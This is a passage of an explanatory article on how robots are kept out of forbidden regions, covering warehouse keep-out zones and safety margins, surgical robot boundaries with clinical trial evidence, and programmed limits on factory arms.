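# How robots are kept out of forbidden areas

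## What a forbidden region is and what enforcing one requires

A forbidden region is a part of space that a robot, or some part of its body, must not enter. Surgeons set such regions around nerves, factory engineers around workstations, pet owners around food bowls, and aviation authorities around airports. The robots have little in common, but the problem is much the same for all of them, and most of it arises in an ordinary warehouse.

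*Keep Out Zones*, a design page for the open-source robot navigation software Nav2, describes a courier robot that has to avoid the area where a forklift unloads pallets from trucks. The robot's own sensors are of limited help because the bay is empty floor between deliveries, which a laser scanner registers as clear. Chae, Seo and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Natural-Language to Nav2* that sensors reveal physical obstacles but not the access rules that operators carry in their heads.

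Keeping a robot out of a forbidden region takes four steps. First, a person or a program defines the region in a form that a computer can test. Second, the robot locates itself relative to that region. Third, its software detects an approach early enough to respond. Finally, the planner picks another route, the motors resist the movement, or the brakes engage. Even if the region is defined perfectly, the robot can still enter it if its position estimate is two metres off or it cannot brake in time.

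### Kinds of region and boundary

The reverse of a forbidden region is a stay-in region, which the robot may not leave. Drone engineers call the two keep-out and keep-in geofences, and *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) notes that a drone can use both at once, which may be useful over cities. In principle, either form can express the other, since a stay-in region forbids everything outside it. In practice, a stay-in region also keeps the robot out of places that nobody thought about, which a list of forbidden regions would let it enter.

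Regions also differ in strictness, from hard zones that a robot may never cross to soft zones that carry a penalty, so the planner prefers another route where one exists. Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones* uses a map value of 100 to close an area completely and values from 1 to 99 to mark it as increasingly undesirable. The tutorial also shows how to create a stay-in region by marking the permitted lanes as free and everything else as occupied.

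The warehouse supervisor can mark the boundary by entering the corners of the bay on the robot's map or by putting cones and tape on the floor. A boundary stored as coordinates works in the dark and behind a stack of pallets, because the robot does not need to see it. But the robot must know its own position accurately, and the stored boundary must be aligned with the physical thing it protects, which is called registration. Cones need neither, and whoever moves the work can move the cones too. But the robot has to see them and recognise what they mean. A laser scanner shows a cone as a small obstacle and the gap between two cones as a way through. If the scanner's beam sweeps above the floor, it misses flat tape altogether.

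### Four methods

A geofence is a boundary in geographic coordinates, which software checks against the vehicle's estimated position. In *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority asks drone operators to give their operating area in latitude and longitude, as a centre with a radius or as a polygon, and to give its vertical extent. Some geofences are fixed around places such as airports, while others are created during a flight, for example as a sphere around another drone.

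Virtual fixtures, or active constraints, are software limits that resist or block a robot's movement across a boundary while a person guides it. Imperial College London's *Active constraints for robot-assisted neurosurgery* describes a robot that prevents motion into delicate tissue and encourages motion along a planned path. In *Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities* (2018), the boundary holds even when a command would move the robot across it.

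A keep-out zone is a forbidden region that a user draws on the robot's map, usually one the robot made of a home or building. *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment* (2019) lists carpets and privacy zones as typical areas to restrict. People in the room cannot see the zone's boundary, but the robot does not cross it.

In a sensor-monitored zone, the robot slows or stops when scanners, light curtains or cameras detect a person or an object. The zone itself may never change, but whether the robot is allowed to keep moving depends on who or what is inside it.

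### Distance to the edge

On a flat floor, the forbidden region is usually a polygon, a list of corner points joined by straight edges. A robot arm or a drone needs a volume. PickNik's *Keepout Zones and Saving/Loading Planning Scene*, a guide to the company's robot arm software, uses boxes, each with a size, a position and an orientation.

The useful quantity is the signed distance from the robot to the region's boundary, which is positive outside the forbidden region, zero on the boundary and negative inside. For a single point, software can measure the distance to the nearest point on each edge of the polygon and keep the shortest. A point-in-polygon test then determines the sign. One common version extends a ray from the point in any direction and counts the edges it crosses; an odd count means the point is inside. For a stay-in region, the signs are reversed.

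A robot's distance from a forbidden region is the smallest signed distance from the region to any point on the robot or whatever it carries. For example, a Nav2 tutorial defines a triangular obstacle with corners at (0.3, 0.5), (−0.4, 1.2) and (−0.4, −0.2), in metres. If a robot's centre is at (−1.4, 0.5), it is 1.0 m from the triangle's nearest edge. If the robot is round with a radius of 0.3 m, its body has 0.7 m of clearance. If it carries a crate that sticks out 0.6 m from its centre towards the triangle, the clearance falls to 0.4 m. For an arm, the measurement includes the elbow, which can swing into a region while the gripper stays well clear.

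This calculation is slow with exact shapes, so engineers often use simpler ones. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) approximates the robot's body as an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and measures the distance from its surface to the obstacle.

### How a polygon becomes blocked cells

Many mobile robots plan on an occupancy grid rather than with polygons. The grid is a map divided into square cells, each of which is free, occupied or unknown. In the format that Nav2 uses, 0 means free, 100 means occupied and −1 means unknown, and values between 0 and 100 are available for soft zones. A keep-out zone on such a grid is a patch of cells that the software marks as occupied even though nothing is there.

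Converting a region from a list of corner points to a set of map cells is called rasterising. Nav2's *Vector Object Server* describes a program that does this, with 0.05 m cells by default, and Nav2's *vector_object_shapes.cpp* contains the code for the individual operations. The program converts the corner points into the map's coordinates and finds the smallest rectangle aligned with the map's grid that contains them, so it doesn't have to test the whole building. It then applies the point-in-polygon test to locations in that rectangle and writes the chosen value, normally 100, into the cells that pass. If the user wants only an outline, the program traces a line of cells from each corner to the next.

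The triangle above has an area of 0.49 square metres, so it fills roughly 200 cells. Each cell is either blocked or open as a whole, so the blocked area has a stepped edge that can be a few centimetres off the drawn line. An error of that size hardly matters in a loading bay, but it would matter a great deal in surgery near a nerve. Regions on a grid can also be changed or removed. The same tutorial replaces the triangle with a four-cornered bar while the system is running, and then deletes every shape.

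The planner usually works on a costmap, a version of the grid in which each cell has a numeric cost. In Chae and colleagues' system, hard zones receive a cost of 254, which the planner treats as a solid obstacle, and soft zones receive 0 to 252. Where several sources describe the same known cell, the highest cost applies, so a soft zone with a low cost cannot erase a real wall.

Navigation software commonly inflates obstacles, surrounding them with a band of penalised cells, so that the planner can treat the robot as a point. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023), a survey of the algorithms in Nav2's software family, explains that for a circular robot the cells still open after inflation are exactly the places where its centre can safely be. A long or rectangular robot needs a further check, because whether it fits depends on which way it faces. Users can overlook inflation when they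 set up keep-out zones. According to Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters*, the software does not inflate these zones by default, so with some planners the robot's centre stays outside the zone but its extremities do not. Adding a separate inflation layer fixes this.

### The safety margin

A robot that starts to brake at the boundary of a forbidden region ends up inside it, so it has to react earlier. The safety margin is the distance from the boundary at which it must react, and is made up of four quantities.

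The position estimate may be wrong by some amount e, and in the bad case the robot is that much closer to the boundary than its software has calculated. Between the moment the robot reaches the trigger point and the moment the brakes bite, a reaction time t passes, in which the robot covers its speed v multiplied by t. Braking at a steady deceleration a takes v / a seconds at an average speed of v / 2, which comes to v² / (2a). And if the software measures from the centre of the robot, it must add the body extent b, the reach from the centre to the furthest part of the body or load. Together:

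margin = e + v × t + v² / (2a) + b

A courier robot moving at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, travels 0.3 m during a reaction time of 0.2 s. Braking at 1 m/s² takes another 1.125 m, and a position error of up to 0.1 m brings the total to 1.525 m. The bumper is 0.3 m from the robot's centre, so the robot has to react when its centre is 1.825 m from the forbidden region.

Speed matters more than anything else in the formula, because it enters once as itself and once squared.

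| Speed | Position error | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Margin before body extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m/s | 0.1 m | 0.15 m | 0.281 m | 0.531 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 1.125 m | 1.525 m |
| 3.0 m/s | 0.1 m | 0.6 m | 4.5 m | 5.2 m |

Doubling the speed from 1.5 to 3.0 m/s doubles the reaction distance and quadruples the braking distance. The margin becomes about 3.4 times as large, reaching 5.2 m, which is wider than many warehouse aisles. This is a good reason to slow robots down near a forbidden region instead of pushing the boundary outward until the aisle is useless. Nav2 lets users mark areas with a lower speed limit much as they mark keep-out zones.

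Drone operators use similar formulas. The *Volume planner instructions* from dipul, the German government's drone platform, list GPS inaccuracy, position-holding error, map error, reaction time, speed and the distance needed for the avoiding manoeuvre as inputs. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, a commercial tool, adds them up and calculates the manoeuvre distance as ½v² / (g × tan φ), where g is gravity and φ is the tilt angle. This is the same braking term, because a drone brakes by leaning back and decelerates at g × tan φ.

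Reaction time can add more to the buffer than braking does. *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) allows 20 seconds for a decision about an aircraft travelling at 128.6 m/s, which gives a buffer of 2,572 m from reaction time alone.

The formula must use the worst position error that can plausibly occur, because an error that is usually within 0.1 m will sometimes be larger. A heavy load or a slippery floor lowers the deceleration, which increases the margin. At 0.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², the courier robot's margin rises from 1.525 m to 2.65 m. The formula also assumes that the boundary stands still. To protect a walking person, factory standards use a related quantity, the protective separation distance, which includes the person's own movement.

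For these reasons, engineers measure stopping distances as well as calculating them. According to a support site's copy of the instructions for MiR mobile robots, the installer should adjust the settings and repeat the brake test until the robot stops in time in every run. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) tested automated factory vehicles that located themselves by radio, with a virtual stop line 30 cm in front of a danger zone. In two configurations, each with 50 runs, the vehicles stopped on average about 37 cm and 35 cm short of the zone. These averages don't show how close the vehicles came in the worst run, and the paper estimates that a true safety guarantee would take 16,369 runs for each configuration.

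### Detecting the approach, and acting on it

The simplest detector compares the signed distance with the margin. A better one also measures how fast the distance is shrinking, since a robot driving along the edge of a bay is in less danger of entering it than one driving straight at it. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) includes a geofence monitor for an autonomous aircraft that uses position, speed and the stated accuracy of the GPS signal, and has thresholds for closeness to the fence and for time. Aviation rules treat the margin as a separate region. BSI (2024), the British standards body, defines a contingency volume as a buffer of airspace around the planned flight volume, and a drone that enters it triggers the operator's contingency procedures.

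Most of the enforcement happens before the robot moves, when the planner treats the region as a wall and routes around it. Planning a route and driving it are separate jobs, and Nav2 keeps one costmap for the overall path and another for the robot's immediate surroundings. If the region is marked only on the path map, the planner avoids it, but the driving software can still stray into it to dodge a pallet. If the region is marked only on the local map, the robot won't enter it, but the planned path may still lead through it. Nav2's usual advice is to mark the region on both maps.

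Another approach is to leave the planner unchanged and check its output. A safety filter is a controller placed between the source of the commands and the motors, and it changes commands that would lead the robot into a forbidden region. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides the filter into a monitor, which evaluates the proposed command, and an intervention mechanism, which replaces an unsafe one. Safety filters are appealing in large part because they work whether the command came from a person, a planner or a neural network.

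The monitor can use a filter based on control barrier functions, which limit how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. Another kind of filter keeps a backup manoeuvre ready, often a full stop, and allows commands as long as the backup would still work. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) adds that this second kind must look further ahead than the time the robot needs to stop. The courier robot at 1.5 m/s needs 1.5 s to brake, so a filter that looks only one second ahead would approve a command that it can no longer undo. Relying on a backup also makes a filter somewhat overcautious. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that such filters often judge safety by whether the backup is feasible, rather than by whether the robot would stay safe if it continued with the original command.

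### Three ways to fail

The boundary itself can be wrong or out of date. If the warehouse moves its unloading to the next bay and nobody edits the map, the robot will keep avoiding the old bay and drive among the forklifts in the new one. A zone can also be misaligned with the map. In Nav2, a keep-out mask can have a different origin and scale from the main map, and the user has to enter both correctly or the zone lands in the wrong place. A new boundary can also arrive too late to affect a motion in progress. PickNik's software applies a newly loaded zone to motions planned afterwards, but does not re-check a trajectory that is already running.

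Even when the boundary is correct, the robot's position estimate can be wrong. The software may then calculate that the robot is outside the forbidden region when it is inside. It can also make the harmless error of reporting a violation that never happened. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) shows a reconnaissance flight in which the aircraft briefly crossed its fence several times, and gives flawed position estimates as one possible reason. Position estimates can be wrong because satellite signals reflect off surfaces, too few satellites are in range, or small errors accumulate.

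A robot can fail to stop at a boundary even when its software has located the boundary correctly. Wind can carry a drone across, for example. In *DesCert* (2022), an aircraft that breaches its permitted range tries to get back inside the margin within five seconds, and if it cannot, it lands and reports its position. Worn brakes and failed actuators can also keep a robot from stopping. A system may even be designed so that the boundary does not directly constrain the motors. In the system of Chae and colleagues, the zones shape the planned path but do not bind the local controller that steers the robot along it.

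These failures need different remedies. A wider margin compensates for position error and slow brakes, up to the limit the engineer assumed. But if a loading bay has moved to the other side of the building, a wider margin doesn't help, and either a person has to update the map or the robot has to be able to recognise the new bay.

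## Surgical robots that resist the surgeon's hand at a boundary

In a robot-assisted knee replacement, the surgeon guides a saw carried by a robot arm and decides when to cut. The arm follows the surgeon's hand while the blade stays within the bone to be removed, and resists at the edge of that volume. A planner can route a courier robot around a loading bay in advance, but it can't plan the path of a surgeon's hand, so the arm has to enforce the boundary when the blade reaches it. The arm also has far less room for error than a courier robot, because ligaments attach to the bone close to the cut and a major artery runs behind the knee.

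### From peg-in-hole tasks to knee surgery

The engineer Louis Rosenberg introduced virtual fixtures in the early 1990s for people who operated robots remotely. His operators put pegs into holes, and he programmed surfaces into their hand controller that pushed back when they strayed. Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007), in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, compare a virtual fixture to a ruler, which lets a person draw a line faster and straighter than freehand. They distinguish guidance fixtures, which help the user along a path or surface, from forbidden-region fixtures, which have no effect until the tool reaches the boundary. Many surgical arms provide both kinds, which makes it hard to tell which kind a clinical trial has tested.

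Brian Davies and his colleagues at Imperial College London applied the idea to bone surgery with the Acrobot, short for "active constraint robot". The surgeon gripped a handle near the cutter and steered. The arm moved easily in the middle of the permitted volume and became stiffer towards the edge.

The best-known system developed from this approach is Mako, a robot arm for hip and knee replacement made by the American company Stryker. According to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes as a surgeon*, it is the most widely used system of its kind. Surgeons use robotic assistance in 6% of knee replacements in the UK, 16% in the US and 42% in Australia.

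### From the scan to the cut

To set the boundary, software turns a CT scan of the patient's leg into a three-dimensional model of the bones, and the surgeon chooses an implant and positions it on the model. The bone that must be removed to fit the implant defines the cutter's stay-in region. The rest of the bone and the surrounding ligaments, nerves and blood vessels are outside this region.

At this point the boundary exists only in the coordinates of the scan. The leg lies in a different place and at a different angle on the operating table, so the software has to align the scan with the leg. The surgeon first fixes pins to the bone, with markers that a camera can follow. A hip replacement with Mako needs three pins, each with its own small incision, according to the trial registry ISRCTN's *Comparing the clinical and cost-effectiveness of robotic assisted total hip replacement* (2021).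 The risk of a fracture or infection from the pins is less than one in 1,000.

The surgeon then touches a series of points on the exposed bone with a tracked probe. The software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that bring those points as close as possible to the surface of the model, which means making this sum as small as it can:

sum of |R × pᵢ + t − qᵢ|²

Here pᵢ is a point the surgeon touched and qᵢ is the nearest point on the model. The nearest points change with the alignment, so the software repeats the calculation until the result stops changing.

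A small sum doesn't guarantee a good registration. If every point lies on one nearly flat patch of bone, the model can slide along that patch and the sum will barely change. Surgeons therefore spread the points over ridges and curved surfaces. Even a 1° rotation error in the registration shifts the boundary by about 0.9 mm at a distance of 50 mm from the centre of the rotation.

During the cut, the camera tracks the markers on the bone and on the arm, and the software keeps recalculating where the blade is relative to the bone. If an assistant bends the leg, the boundary moves with it. If one of the pins holding the bone markers loosens, the markers can shift relative to the bone, and the arm will enforce the misplaced boundary as firmly as it did the correct one. To catch this, surgeons can touch a reference point on the bone with the probe and compare its measured position with the stored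 one.

### Arms that push back

Engineers have two ways to make an arm resist. One is to use an impedance arm, which is light and has little friction, so the user can push it around easily. Its motors resist by applying forces. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the da Vinci, a keyhole surgery system in which the surgeon controls instruments remotely from a console.

The boundary of an impedance arm is a virtual spring. Once the tool has crossed the boundary, the motors push it back with a force that grows with the depth:

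force = stiffness × penetration

The tool meets no resistance until it crosses the boundary. If the surgeon pushes with 5 N, roughly the weight of a half-litre bottle of water, and the boundary's stiffness is 1,000 N/m, the tool comes to rest 5 mm inside the forbidden region. That distance would be negligible for a warehouse robot, but at the back of a knee it could take the tool from bone into an artery.

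The controller works in steps, which limits how far a stiffer spring can solve the problem. It reads the tool's position, calculates a force and holds that force until the next reading, one sampling period T later. While the tool moves inward at speed v, the force is therefore too low by an average of stiffness × v × T / 2. When it moves out at the same speed, the delay makes the force too high by the same amount. The virtual spring therefore gives back more energy than it took in. The delay acts like a damper working in reverse, with a strength of stiffness × T / 2.

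Unless the arm's own damping absorbs this extra energy, the tool can start to buzz or bounce against the boundary. If the controller adds no virtual damping, the physical damping has to be greater than the reversed damping, which gives:

stiffness < 2 × physical damping / T

Suppose the arm has a physical damping of 0.5 N·s/m and takes 1,000 readings per second. The stiffness limit is then 1,000 N/m, at which a 5 N push moves the tool 5 mm past the boundary. Reducing the penetration to 0.1 mm would take a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, which requires either 50,000 readings per second or a physical damping of 25 N·s/m. With that much damping, the surgeon would have to overcome 2.5 N of drag to move the tool at 100 mm/s, even in the middle of the permitted volume. Some penetration would remain at any finite stiffness.

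The formula is somewhat conservative because it has to hold for almost any user. Abbott and colleagues describe tests on a remote-controlled device with one axis of movement, in which people with large and small hands deliberately tried to make the boundary unstable. The experimenters recorded the stiffest boundary that each person failed to destabilize. A model that included the worst plausible user predicted these limits much less conservatively than a rule based on energy alone. Engineers who know how hands behave can therefore use a stiffer spring, up to a limit.

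A moving tool can also penetrate the boundary when nobody is pushing it. Hennekens, Constantinescu and Steinbuch measured this in *Continuous Impulsive Force Controller for Forbidden-Region Virtual Fixtures*, using a hand-operated device that moved a simulated 2 kg object. The user brought the object up to speed and let go just before it reached the boundary, which had a stiffness of 15,000 N/m and some virtual damping. Without damping, conservation of energy would give penetrations of 0.58, 1.15 and 1.73 mm at the three speeds they tested. The measured penetrations were somewhat lower, as expected with damping. Two additional controllers reduced them further by applying a short, strong force to stop the object, either once on entry or repeatedly while it was inside.

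| Speed at the boundary | Spring and damper | One added impulse | Repeated impulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm/s | 0.45 mm | 0.15 mm | 0.12 mm |
| 100 mm/s | 0.82 mm | 0.34 mm | 0.24 mm |
| 150 mm/s | 1.31 mm | 0.49 mm | 0.42 mm |

The impulses require large forces. The controller used by Hennekens and colleagues ran at 512 steps per second, and stopping a 2 kg object moving at 150 mm/s within one step takes about 154 N. The repeated version kept the object inside the forbidden region for 0.20 to 0.29 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for the ordinary spring. A surgeon who kept pushing with 5 N would push the object a further 0.33 mm into the region. Hennekens and colleagues had not yet proved that the repeated version was stable.

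Since the penetration never quite disappears, a designer can move the virtual boundary slightly in front of the real one as a very small safety margin. In bone surgery, however, the implant won't fit properly if the margin protects bone that has to be removed.

### Arms that do not move

An admittance arm is too heavily geared for the user to push directly. Instead, a sensor measures the force of the user's hand, and the controller converts that force into a speed for the arm. If the controller commands no movement into the forbidden region, the arm can resist before the tool enters it.

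Suppose the arm moves at 2 mm/s for each newton of force. The surgeon pushes with 5 N at an angle to the boundary, so that 3 N points into the forbidden region and 4 N points along its edge. Away from the boundary, the tool would move at 10 mm/s in the direction of the push. At the boundary, the controller sets the inward part of this motion to zero, so the tool slides along the edge at 8 mm/s. Pushing harder in the same direction makes the tool slide faster without entering the forbidden region.

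The Steady-Hand Robot at Johns Hopkins University, designed for microsurgery, is an admittance arm, which senses the force of the surgeon's hand and moves in response. Because the arm is rigid and slow, it also steadies the hand that holds it. It can enforce a fixed boundary by not moving past it, which is safer than using a virtual spring that stores energy and can throw the tool back. However, an admittance arm needs a force sensor and always feels slower and heavier than a light arm.

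The tool can still cross the boundary slightly because metal bends. If the tip of an arm has a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, a push of 5 N deflects it by 0.5 mm even if no motor moves. The Hopkins researchers reproduced this by putting a spring between the tool and the motorised stage that carried it. They tested boundaries that shifted to allow for the robot's momentum or for the behaviour of the user's hand. Abbott and colleagues report that both adjustments were effective at keeping the tool out of the true forbidden region in tests with eight users.

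In remote surgery, the surgeon's hand and the instrument are not physically connected, so software can place an invisible point, called a proxy, between them. The proxy follows the hand but stays at the edge of the forbidden region if the hand crosses the boundary. The instrument follows the proxy, so it remains outside even when the hand goes too far. Engineers can also put a virtual spring at either end. A spring at the surgeon's end was better at rejecting commands into the forbidden region, while one at the patient's end was better at resisting a disturbance to the instrument itself.

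Surgeons can sometimes see that a boundary is in the wrong place, which raises the question of whether they should be able to override it. The Hopkins group studied a similar situation with guidance fixtures on the Steady-Hand Robot. Users followed a curve more accurately with guidance, but when the task required them to leave the curve, stronger guidance made them significantly slower and slightly less accurate. If a boundary yields to a hard push, the surgeon can override it when it is wrong but is also more likely to cross it by accident. Abbott and colleagues doubt that an admittance boundary that lets the tool through still counts as a forbidden region.

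### Bone and soft tissue

Bone suits the method because it keeps its shape. The software can locate every point on a thigh bone from six numbers, three for the bone's position and three for its rotation. Bone also holds the pins firmly, and when the saw removes one part, the rest stays as it was in the scan.

A liver moves with each breath and changes shape when an instrument presses on it or the surgeon cuts it. Six numbers for position and orientation cannot describe these changes, and a scan from the previous day shows a shape that the organ no longer has. Delay also causes error. If tissue moves at 20 mm/s and the stored boundary is a tenth of a second old, the boundary is 2 mm out of place.

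Software can build the boundary from live images and update it as the tissue moves. A pair of cameras, or a depth camera, measures the distance to many points on the visible surface, and the software turns those points into a model of the surface. Abbott and colleagues describe an early example for eye surgery, which used stereo cameras to reconstruct the workspace and track the tool. The robot let the user move along the shortest path to a chosen target on the surface and set the permitted speed to zero on arrival.

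The accuracy of such a boundary depends on the resolution and calibration of the cameras and on the tracking software. Changes in light or an object blocking the view can disrupt the tracking. Cameras also show only the surface. They can help keep an instrument off the outside of an organ, but the position of a nerve a few millimetres below has to come from a scan, which brings back the problem of registration.

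In keyhole surgery, the boundary also has to protect organs from the instrument's long shaft, which can press on them while the surgeon watches the tip. Abbott and colleagues summarise work by Li and Taylor, whose software used a three-dimensional model of the workspace to find joint movements that kept the tip on a set path and the shaft out of a forbidden region.

Boundaries that change during the operation are called dynamic active constraints. The 2018 paper on vector field inequalities, mentioned earlier, limits how fast the distance between tool and boundary may shrink:

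approach speed ≤ η × (distance − safe distance)

The constant η sets how abruptly the tool slows down. With η = 2 per second, a tool with 10 mm to spare may approach at 20 mm/s, and a tool with 1 mm to spare at only 2 mm/s. This limit applies to the speed at which the tool and tissue approach each other, so if the tissue moves towards the tool at 5 mm/s when only 1 mm is left, the tool has to back away at 3 mm/s. The robot then makes a movement that the surgeon did not ask for, which gives up the main safety advantage of an admittance arm. A wrong measurement of the tissue could make the instrument jump when it should have stayed still.

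*Forbidden region dynamic active constraints for tele-operative surgery*, by Cui at Imperial College London, describes tests of a dynamic boundary on a research version of the da Vinci. The robot's position readings drifted, so Cui first developed a way to recalibrate it during use. In bench tests, the system kept a preset safety distance in every trial. In a pilot study, it kept the distance better than human users did without assistance. These results are encouraging for a controller, but neither experiment involved a living patient, whose tissue bleeds and changes as the surgeon cuts it.

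### Clinical evidence

The best evidence on patients comes from bone surgery. RACER-Knee, a British trial published in *The Lancet* in August 2026, randomly assigned 339 patients to knee replacement with Mako or with conventional instruments. Thirty-three surgeons at ten hospitals treated them. To keep patients from finding out which operation they had received, the researchers gave everyone the same CT scan beforehand and made small sham cuts in the conventional group where the pins would have gone in a Mako operation (Vaishya, 2026, *RACER-Knee Trial*). Both groups received the same type of implant.

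The main measure was the Forgotten Joint Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when patients notice their artificial joint less in daily life. After a year, the average was 49.2 in the robotic group and 50.2 in the conventional group, according to HealthDay's *Robotic arm assisted TKR offers similar outcome to conventional TKR* (2026). After adjustment, the conventional group scored 1.5 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 points higher to 4.5 points lower. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 12-point difference, and a benefit that large is very unlikely. Pain and walking ability were also similar. Robotic operations took 10.5 minutes longer on average and cost about £950 more.

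The robot did carry out the plan more precisely. The leg's alignment differed from the planned angle by 2.0° with the robot and 2.8° without it. Edward Davis, one of the trial's two chief investigators, argues that surgeons need to better understand the ideal position for a knee replacement before they can make full use of this precision. That seems the most natural reading of the result, because a boundary that holds the saw to the plan helps the patient little if the plan was wrong for that knee.

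The improvement in alignment cannot be credited to the boundary alone, either. Mako combines a scan-based plan, a camera that tracks the bone, an arm that guides the saw and a boundary that resists it at the edge. The first three largely determine the angle of the cut. The boundary should add protection for the tissue around the bone, but the trial provides less evidence on that. Sixteen patients in each group, about 9%, had a serious adverse event. This is reassuring about the system as a whole, but an injury that affects one patient in 100 would be expected in fewer than two patients per group.

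*The BMJ* published two larger studies, based on the UK's National Joint Registry, on 30 September 2026. The knee study covered 697,145 operations, of which 22,111 were robotic. HealthDay's *Implant, Patient Survival Do Not Differ for Robotic and Conventional Total Joint* (2026) reports that the five-year survival of total knee implants was 98.6% with a robot and 98.5% without one. The researchers also found no difference in the risk of complications during surgery, the outcome most closely related to the purpose of a cutting boundary. If the boundary prevents many injuries that surgeons would otherwise record, the study should have had a fair chance of detecting the effect.

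The hip study covered 666,283 operations, 10,203 of them robotic, and again found no difference in the overall risk of repeat surgery. But repeat surgery for a badly positioned implant was about half as common after robotic operations, with a hazard ratio of 0.53. This is the clearest clinical benefit in either study. It probably comes more from planning and guidance than from a forbidden region, since it involves placing the implant correctly rather than avoiding cuts in the wrong tissue.

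Both studies are observational. The researchers matched patients on factors such as age, diagnosis and the surgeon's experience, but warned that unmeasured differences may have influenced the results, according to Hindustan Times' *Robotic hip, knee surgeries no better than conventional ones*. The average follow-up of 2.5 years was also short for implants that should last for decades. RACER-Hip, the sister trial to RACER-Knee, will provide a randomised comparison for hips. The Royal Orthopaedic Hospital in Birmingham says the trial recruited 391 patients, and ISRCTN lists it as ongoing.

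Some smaller studies favour the robot. Guerreiro, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten joint score one year after robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty*, looked back at 181 patients and found scores of 72.5 with a robot and 61.8 without. The 10.7-point gap is more than twice the largest benefit within RACER-Knee's confidence interval. The patients were not randomly assigned to their operations, so differences between the groups could explain some or all of the gap. A randomised trial by Bollars, Nathwani and colleagues, *Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty showed better clinical outcomes than conventional*, provides stronger evidence. They reported better results with the robot after one year, although they called them preliminary. Their handheld robot needs no prior scan, so the findings do not directly contradict a trial of Mako.

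Other studies compared groups that differed in more than the use of a robot. *Substantial improvement in short-term survivorship in patients receiving robotic arm-assisted medial unicompartmental* (2026) found a 78% lower risk of repeat surgery after robotic partial knee replacements at a hospital in Brisbane. The robotic and conventional groups received different makes of implant, which may account for part of the difference. The British registry found no significant difference for the same operation, and in its raw figures 96.4% of robotic implants survived five years, compared with 97.8% of conventional ones. In *Functional alignment with robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty is associated with reduced early* (2026), the robotic patients also had a different alignment target, which could explain their lower early pain.

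To find out what the boundary contributes, researchers would have to give both groups the same scan, plan and tracking, and switch off the arm's resistance in one group. *A prospective randomised controlled trial of mechanical axis with soft tissue release* isolates alignment in a similar way, with surgeons using Mako in both groups and changing only the alignment target. Computer navigation, which shows the surgeon where the tool is but leaves the hand free, would make a useful comparison for the boundary. In *From My Perspective…The Incision Point…The Robot in the Room* (2026), the surgeon Michael Meneghini asks whether a mechanical arm adds anything to a skilled surgeon with navigation. If the boundary halved an injury rate from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need roughly 4,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, almost 28 times as many in total as took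 part in RACER-Knee.

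## Factory robots: programmed limits and zones watched by sensors

Unlike a surgical arm, which moves when a surgeon moves it, a factory arm runs its program by itself, often at a metre per second or more, while people walk nearby. Factories traditionally put a fence around the robot. But a fence takes up floor space and gets in the way of workers who bring parts every few minutes, so engineers sometimes leave one side open.

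In an example cell, an arm with a reach of 1.5 m loads metal parts into a machine. Fences close three sides, and an operator wheels trays of parts up to the fourth side from an aisle. Two layers of protection replace the missing fence. Programmed limits keep the arm on its own side of the cell whether or not anyone is there, and sensors on the open side slow or stop it when a person comes close. Neither layer is enough by itself. *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), from the robot maker ABB, describes the company's programmed limits as one component of a cell's safety system, which relies on other equipment, such as light barriers, to detect where the operator is.

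### Keeping the arm inside its limits

The arm's base stays bolted to the floor, so the controller can work out where the arm is without a map or a camera. A sensor at each motor, called an encoder or a resolver, measures how far the motor has turned. The lengths of the arm's segments supply the rest. Seen from above, an arm with two segments of length L₁ and L₂ and joint angles θ₁ and θ₂ has its tool at:

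x = L₁ × cos θ₁ + L₂ × cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ × sin θ₁ + L₂ × sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

With segments of 0.8 m and 0.7 m and both joints at 30°, the tool is at x = 1.04 m and y = 1.01 m. If the arm's stay-in region ends at y = 1.2 m, the tool is 0.19 m inside the limit. A real arm usually has six joints, which makes the calculation longer, but the method is the same. The calculation is also precise, since an error of 0.1° in the first joint moves the tool by less than 3 mm at full reach.

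One broken sensor could still make the result wrong, so ABB's zone function, SafeMove, runs on a separate safety controller that receives two sets of values. The main computer sends the position it has ordered each motor to take, and the drive system sends the position the motor has reached. If the two differ by more than the permitted lag, the drive system isn't working properly. Two processors working in parallel then compare the arm's position and speed with the limits, and the safety controller stops the robot or sends a warning signal if either value is out of bounds.

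A resolver measures the motor's angle within a single turn, so the software also has to count whole turns. If the gears turn a joint once for every 100 turns of its motor, a count that is off by one makes the calculated joint angle wrong by 3.6°, and at full reach the tool is about 9 cm from where the software places it. Counting errors need a separate check, so the safety controller stores the joint angles for a reference position. When the arm is in that position, the software compares the angles it has calculated with the stored ones.

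Dual Check Safety, the competing system from the Japanese company FANUC, checks position and speed in several coordinate systems, according to the trade article *Detailed Introduction to Dual Check Safety (DCS) in Robotic Work Cells*.

ABB warns that braking starts only after the arm has crossed a programmed limit, so the limit needs a safety margin too. For an arm moving at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and a stopping time of 0.3 s, the engineer has to set the limit at least 0.25 m inside the line that the arm must never cross.

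### What safety-rated means

A zone that stops the arm in every test may still fall short of a safety-rated zone. The difference appears when a component fails.

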